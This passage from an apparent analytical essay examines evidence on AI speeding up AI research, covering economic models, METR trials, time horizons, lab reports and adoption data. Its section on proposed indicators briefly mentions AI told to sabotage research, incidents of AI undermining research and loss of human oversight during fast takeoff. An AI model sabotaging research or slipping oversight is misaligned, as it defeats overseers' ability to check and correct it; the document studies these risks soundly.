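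The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that the version using raw computing power has better data. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the result, which in fact changed completely.

The other version has a more serious data problem. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant even though their cost rose enormously, which pushes the estimated elasticity down. Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

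The ratio of one third is also in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if the ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody can be confident that it stayed the same when the sources differ this much on one company in one year.

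Either answer is plausible. AI researchers might get better at predicting how a method will work at full scale from tests a thousandth of the size, so a fixed supply of chips would support many more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model includes such predictions but assumes that researchers' skill at them stays constant, and an automated laboratory would have a strong incentive to improve it. But if important ideas do need full-scale tests, each round of improvement would take at least as long as a large training run, which would also set a minimum for the generation time that Ord considers crucial.

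AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks this is worth losing some experiments, but it didn't publish the starting share, so the loss could still be small.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, sets experiments aside and considers whether AI could take over human research labor fast enough. His model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Improvement at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, so many copies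 of a mediocre system can replace a good one within a task, but not across research as a whole.

The next table applies Tadepalli's equations, with a task elasticity of 0.61, to a laboratory with 100 human researchers. It shows how the two parts interact and gives research output as the number of humans it would take to do the same research without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor worth 900 researchers | AI labor worth 9,000 | Unlimited AI labor |
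|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 540 | 590 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 6,400 | 37,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 13 million |

If AI can do half of the tasks, ten times as much AI labor increases research by less than a third, because the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If AI labor is worth 900 researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same labor is spread over more tasks. With a fixed number of chips, the amount of AI labor can grow only if AI runs more efficiently. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both the share of tasks AI can do and its efficiency to improve fast enough.

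Tadepalli measures each part by a return to research, which has to be above 1:

- efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort
- capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − task elasticity) × growth of research effort)

Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures gives efficiency returns of 1.07, which is the same kind of measure as *r*, applied to the cost of running AI.

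Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts.

1. The time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.
2. About 46% of this growth comes from better software and the rest from more training computing, which an explosion on fixed chips wouldn't have.
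3. Human professionals' times on 96 test tasks indicate how much work consists of long tasks. A curve fitted to the longest ones implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.
4. Combining these figures and comparing them with staff growth gives capability returns of 3.45.

Taken literally, the estimate implies that better software alone would automate about two thirds of the remaining human research work every year. Jones and Tonetti's figure for US private business was 1.7%. AI research could well be much easier to automate than the economy, but the estimate needs caution. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months. If the curve starts at one hour instead of four, capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold but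 no longer by a wide margin.

To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published studies.

| | Main estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

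In 49% of simulations, both returns were above 1 and an explosion followed. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and too old. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations.

The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new models, and uses computing power only to run AI researchers. The 49% therefore describes how often AI labor could sustain an explosion if there were no other constraints. Tadepalli mentions another measure of research effort, which includes computing for experiments and grows faster than staff alone. Using it would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, and progress would slow down.

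The model also leaves out two other things that could make an explosion more likely. It assumes people always keep some tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also counts an AI with better judgment than any human about which ideas to pursue only as more efficient at that task, although such an AI might change the course of the whole field.

Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning everything else would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

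### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, from the release of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train an equally good model by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. A related method, similar to the calculation of TFP, attributes to algorithms whatever improvement the growth of computing power doesn't explain.

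The results vary a lot. In the next table, the top four rows are the estimates Tadepalli combined, and the others come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The last column gives the efficiency returns each estimate would imply, given Tadepalli's figure for staff growth.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
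| Computing to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Computing to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Language model training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
| All software progress, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.5 |
| All software progress, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.7 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. An explosion depends most directly on the computing needed to run a model, since that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. But the estimate of how fast that need is falling is based on the prices of a small number of openly available models over about a year and a half. Prices are also an imprecise measure of computing needs. The price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper chips, companies'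 pricing decisions and extra spending on training that makes models cheaper to run. The 3.2-fold figure removes the effect of cheaper chips.

The estimate of a small gain, 1.09 times a year, comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular inventions, then extrapolated the results to the scale of the largest models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Inventions that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 over 11 years from everything else.

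Suppose a new design saves no computing power when a company trains a small model but saves 90% when it trains a huge one. Anyone who measures efficiency while models are growing will record a tenfold improvement, though the design would have saved nothing without the growth in computing power. If most algorithmic progress is like this, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of useful improvements, even with millions of AI researchers, because further gains would require larger training runs.

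But in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large models because computing power kept growing. Nobody has an incentive to discover algorithms that need more chips than anyone has. An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would likewise concentrate on methods that work at its existing scale. It could therefore find such methods much faster than researchers have in the past, though nobody knows how many remain to be found.

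Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate based on running costs and a sixth to each of the other three. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, while using only that estimate would make an explosion impossible in the model. Because the result is so close to the threshold, it mostly reflects how Tadepalli weighted conflicting studies.

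The estimated returns depend equally on the growth of research effort, which is the denominator of the ratio. Tadepalli uses staff growth at the leading laboratories since late 2022, but two of the training estimates cover the decade before that. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow only about 23% a year. If those people produce most of the improvements, the same efficiency progress required much less growth in effort, and efficiency returns would be above 4. Headcounts also include salespeople and lawyers, which distorts the growth rate unless their share of the staff stays constant.

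Other published estimates of *r* vary just as widely. They include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most are above 1, but a sizable error in measuring progress or effort could mean that the true values are not.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects progress that is extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

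Naam says the model behind his chart of the loop's strength comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight other economists. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Gaining a point takes about 15% more effective computing power, which can come from chips or better algorithms. They estimate that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point therefore has to make AI research about 15% more productive, which is enough to produce the next point.

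They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when the company's best model scored 16 points lower, the benefit wasn't clearly above zero. On these numbers, the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two to sustain itself, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

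However, Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also covers only human work, while research needs chips as well. If labor is a third of research, making it four times as productive raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger. Replacing the fourfold figure with the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey, without adjusting for chips, gives a gap of about 3.5 to 7 times. Naam's range is therefore plausible, but it depends on how much to discount engineers' reports of their own productivity.

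The average also hides a trend. If AI's effect on productivity went from twofold to fourfold during the last four of those 16 points, the gain would be about 19% a point, already above the threshold before any discount. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so a loop that has been too weak over the past two years may not stay that way. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say the evidence for bottlenecks isn't strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

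*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's other arguments. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the last. He also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more chips and money, and that there is no sign yet of progress accelerating.

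The need for more resources is well supported. Leading laboratories have more than doubled their staff every year, and the world's supply of AI chips has grown even faster. Naam suggests that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace, which makes sense if companies can't keep increasing staff and chips this quickly. But the history of chip density shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion.

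Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from spending data. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more research money. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Naam, by contrast, claims there are no signs of acceleration.

METR also reported an acceleration after studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup of late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Smith cautions that the report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. The report is good evidence that AI has affected the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A tool that permanently doubles the speed of research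 would also cause an acceleration, but only until everyone was using it.

Progress could even pass the threshold for a while and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI improves only some of the algorithms used to train a model and the others then limit progress. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed on that chip.

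By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. As Smith quotes him, Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI has recently excelled. In both, a system can practice thousands of times on problems with checkable answers and make progress by persistently combining ideas from different fields. Patel adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed.

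AI's rapid improvement in mathematics is a good reply to the argument that AI can do only short research tasks, because its mathematical ability was also poor at first. It is a less convincing reply to the argument that a shortage of chips will limit AI research. Checking a proof takes very little computing power, while checking whether a new training method works in the largest models may take weeks on thousands of chips. If small experiments are usually enough, progress in AI research may follow mathematics fairly closely, but otherwise even a laboratory with the best researchers could spend most of its time waiting for results.

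## Experiments and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Most estimates of the self-improvement loop use data from years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do part of it, so researchers can try to observe AI's effect on the speed of research directly. The cleanest way is an experiment in which people do some of their work with AI and some without.

### METR's trials with software developers

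METR published the best-known experiment of this kind in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Most of the tasks were small enough to finish in an hour or two. Without random assignment, developers might have used AI only for the tasks that suit it, which would have made AI look more useful than it is.

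The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet they believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts.

The slowdown is poor evidence about AI today, because the tools dated from early 2025 and the developers were experts working on projects they already knew well. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up matters more now. It suggests that people who use AI all day can be wrong even about whether it saves them time, and much of what AI companies report about their own research depends on the same kind of judgment.

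METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR 2026). Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

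For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves no time on eight of them and 90% of the time on the other two, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 16.4, or by 18%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures no benefit.

One developer in METR's late 2025 experiment also finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks its results are probably a lower bound on the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favor AI, and gets a speedup of about 20%, far below what AI companies report. But reweighting the results of the developers who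 took part can't show how much AI helped the keenest users, who stayed out of the trial.

### Time horizons

Testing AI systems on their own avoids this problem, since nobody has to give up their tools. METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of this kind. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
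3. METR fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

One of the harder tasks is to take a program that tests trading strategies and speed it up by rewriting parts of it to run on graphics chips. This takes a programmer about eight hours, according to Understanding AI.

The next table combines figures from that article and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's account of AI's role in the company's research.

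| AI system | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The time horizon now doubles about every four months, down from about seven, so it grows about eightfold a year instead of about threefold.

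The last row gives a minimum because METR had almost run out of tasks long enough to test the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that AI is weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

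Research doesn't speed up in proportion to AI time horizons, partly because a 50% success rate leaves a lot of work for people. Suppose an AI system attempts an eight-hour task and succeeds half the time. A researcher needs an hour to check the result and does the whole task by hand if the AI has failed. The average time is 1 + 0.5 × 8, or five hours, a speedup of 1.6 times. If checking takes four hours, there is no speedup. With an 80% success rate and one hour of checking, the researcher would work about three times as fast. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that it is always much shorter than the 50% one.

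Real research is also messier than the test tasks. Its goals are often unclear, projects depend on other people's work, and it can take weeks to find out whether something worked. Tadepalli's estimate of how fast AI is taking over research tasks is based on time horizons, so it may be too high for the same reason.

### Reports from inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026 on how their own researchers use AI. Favaro and Clark report that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

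The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was four times. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) similarly considered an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing, and because people are bad at estimating such effects.

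Anthropic also has measurements that don't depend on how productive people feel. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results show very rapid progress on a research task with a clear goal, but they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was.

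Anthropic also tested models' research judgment. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model had the better idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

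OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its human researchers. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the researchers. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI had many more chips by then, so AI doesn't explain all of the increase.

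These agents still needed a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says overall progress will probably speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

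### From code to progress

AI's share of the code, the time it saves on each task and its effect on overall progress are different quantities, so AI can write a very large share of the code while having only a tiny effect on overall progress.

Imagine a researcher who works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. (Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of software development.)

1. AI starts writing 90% of the code. The researcher still has to explain what it should do and check it, so coding takes four hours a week instead of 12.
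2. A week's work now takes 32 hours, so the researcher gets 1.25 times as much done.
3. Research also needs chips. If labor accounts for a third of research costs, the compute-labor elasticity is 1 and the number of chips stays the same, total research effort rises to 1.25^(1/3), or 1.08 times its old level.
4. If software supplies half of AI progress and grows in proportion to research effort, overall progress is only 4% faster.

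The next table compares this laboratory with one where AI also writes 90% of the code but makes researchers four times as productive at everything they do.

| | AI speeds up coding only | AI speeds up all work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% | 90% |
| Researchers' productivity | 1.25 times | 4 times |
| Research effort, with chips fixed | 1.08 times | 1.6 times |
| Overall AI progress | 1.04 times | 1.3 times |

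AI's share of the code is a very poor measure of how much AI speeds up progress. According to a guess in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive, because people use cheap AI to write a lot of low-value code.

Estimates also differ on how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic has estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which the post interprets as about 40 times. The assumptions in the table give 27 times. Lowering that to five without changing the other assumptions would require labor to count for about two thirds of research instead of one third. The gap between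 five and 40 therefore largely reflects the disagreement about compute bottlenecks.

### Measuring overall progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the third quantity directly. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, chips, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

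Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look too fast. But its models may also be less specialized for benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

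METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the causes' contributions add together, progress without AI's extra contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

Under the assumptions in the table, researchers would have to be about 11 times as productive to produce an effect this large, far more than they reported in March. AI may have become much more useful since then, or the assumptions may understate how much labor matters in AI research. Benchmark scores may also be rising faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure.

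The comparison also depends on what counts as normal progress. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began to focus on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline comes almost entirely from after that change, so Anthropic's recent pace is about double one that was already fast. But the 2024 speedup shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress before AI does much of the research.

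Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is one of the few pieces of evidence about compute bottlenecks from inside a laboratory, so it is frustrating that the public can't see what it is based on.

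Anthropic's public report was more cautious, saying in August that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was technically correct, but most readers would probably have imagined a smaller number.

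The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

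The measurement can't show whether the speedup compounds. Suppose AI makes research twice as fast and the next generation of AI makes it only 2.2 times as fast. Progress then stays fast but soon stops accelerating. If the next generation instead makes research four times as fast, Cotra's extrapolation looks much more reasonable. In either case, the laboratory would have reported the same factor of two in October 2026, so the next few measurements will be more informative than this one.

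### Proposed indicators

A single benchmark index is an unreliable way to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track.

| Source of data | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare on such tasks; whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given performance |
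| Staff surveys | Use of AI and productivity gains; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; how often AI's work has defects; incidents in which AI undermines research |
| Company-wide data | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

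Chan and colleagues stress that no single indicator is reliable and that indicators work best in combination. For example, computing's share of a company's spending would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if experiments became more expensive. If the company also reported how it divides its computing power, outsiders could tell whether the extra chips were running AI researchers or larger experiments.

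About half of the indicators concern oversight as well as speed. AI could write code and run experiments faster than people can check them, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves could lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. This loss of oversight was alignment researchers' original worry about a fast takeoff, but it can happen even if progress never becomes explosive. A company would have reason to slow down if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work also rose.

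The most useful indicators for predicting takeoff speed are probably efficiency gains and how companies divide their computing power between research and other uses. Tadepalli found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in his model, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing power companies used for research. Companies already have much of this data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report it, because what they now publish voluntarily is incomplete and uneven. The paper's most striking figure comes from one of these voluntary reports, in which Anthropic says that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

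### Real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested AI systems on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, instead of on benchmark problems. The tasks required the systems to gather information, use tools and meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best average score, 65%.

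In November, Epoch AI reported results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in an AI system that had to decide which experiments to continue.

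Fable 5.2's pass rate of zero understates how well it did. It averaged 82%, which is 17 points better than the best model a month earlier if the two rounds are comparable. A strict standard can show no progress for a long time and then a lot at once, because work that is almost good enough still fails. But when work is only 82% right, someone still has to find and fix the rest.

### Will AI research follow mathematics?

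In 2026, AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November it contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In July 2025, the best score on the benchmark's top tier was about 5%.

These results changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, with AI research among the first fields after mathematics. He thinks AI research is like mathematics because both let AI practice on problems with checkable answers.

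Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI are years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal before it has good judgment about which problems to work on.

However, success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over even to nearby fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software gap is small, and both models are very good at coding. But leading in mathematics evidently isn't enough to lead in coding, even though work in both fields is easy to check.

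The biggest problem for Patel's comparison is still that proofs are much easier to check than training methods. As a rough illustration, if each attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of working, an AI system that makes 5,000 attempts will find a proof more than 99% of the time, and a computer can pick it out from the failures. If each idea for improving a large AI model also has a 0.1% chance of working, but a laboratory can run only 20 full-scale tests a year, it has a 2% chance of finding even one improvement in that year. To raise that to 50%, it would have to choose ideas that are about 34 times as likely to work.

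This also explains why AI can solve famous problems but fail at an ordinary week's work at Epoch AI. In mathematics, one success in thousands of attempts is enough. Research plans can't be checked automatically, so producing thousands of them only helps if the system can recognize a good one.

A laboratory can choose its 20 ideas by first testing thousands on small models. Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses, so the answer depended partly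 on scale.

A laboratory could also get better at guessing which ideas will work before it tests them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If this ability improves as quickly as AI's mathematical ability did, AI will need far fewer expensive experiments for each discovery, and Patel's comparison will hold up much better.

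Training time could still be a constraint. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a lab that needs such a run to confirm each major improvement can test only about four a year, however good its ideas are. It can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of their recent progress has come from these shorter cycles.

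## Adoption, jobs and output since 2023

Both sides also cite statistics from outside the AI companies. People who think diffusion limits AI's effects, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to improve much faster than businesses change how they work. If they're right, AI use should be wide but shallow, and productivity should rise slowly. People who expect a fast takeoff disagree about what should happen first. Some think AI will soon fit into a company as easily as a new employee, which would make adoption quick. Others expect the early changes to happen almost entirely inside AI laboratories, so they wouldn't expect to see much effect in this year's economic data.

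### Wide but shallow use

According to the Census Bureau's survey, 25.0% of US businesses now use AI (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the rate is above 60%. Most businesses are small, so these figures understate how many people work somewhere that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment.

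Surveys of workers give higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. The next table adds figures from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier Gallup results from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people at companies worldwide, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

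| Measure | Earlier | Latest (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI | 18% (last winter) | 25% |
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 21% (2023) | 53% |
| US employees using it every day | 12% (fall 2025) | 16% |
| Large companies using AI agents beyond trials | 27% (2025) | 40% |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on profit | about 37% (2025) | 37% |
| Companies crediting AI with a significant effect and at least 5% of profit | about 6% (2025) | 6% |

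The Census figures don't show the whole trend since 2023 because the survey question changed in November 2025, from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Since then, adoption has risen about seven percentage points in a year. If it follows the usual S-shaped curve at that pace, half of businesses will use AI by about 2029, less than seven years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers took more than two decades to reach half of households.

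Businesses have also gone from overestimating their future use of AI to underestimating it. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies.

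Adoption figures count a business as a user even if it pays for only one chatbot subscription. In Gallup's survey, 65% of employees at organizations with AI say it has made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. Factories in the early years of electric motors similarly adopted the technology without changing much about how they worked.

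The profit figures also fit the diffusion-limited view. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents say AI has made them more productive, yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profit hasn't moved. Some respondents may be wrong about their own productivity, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Real productivity gains also may not raise profits. If every law firm in a city uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, competition may force them all to cut prices, and their clients get most of the benefit.

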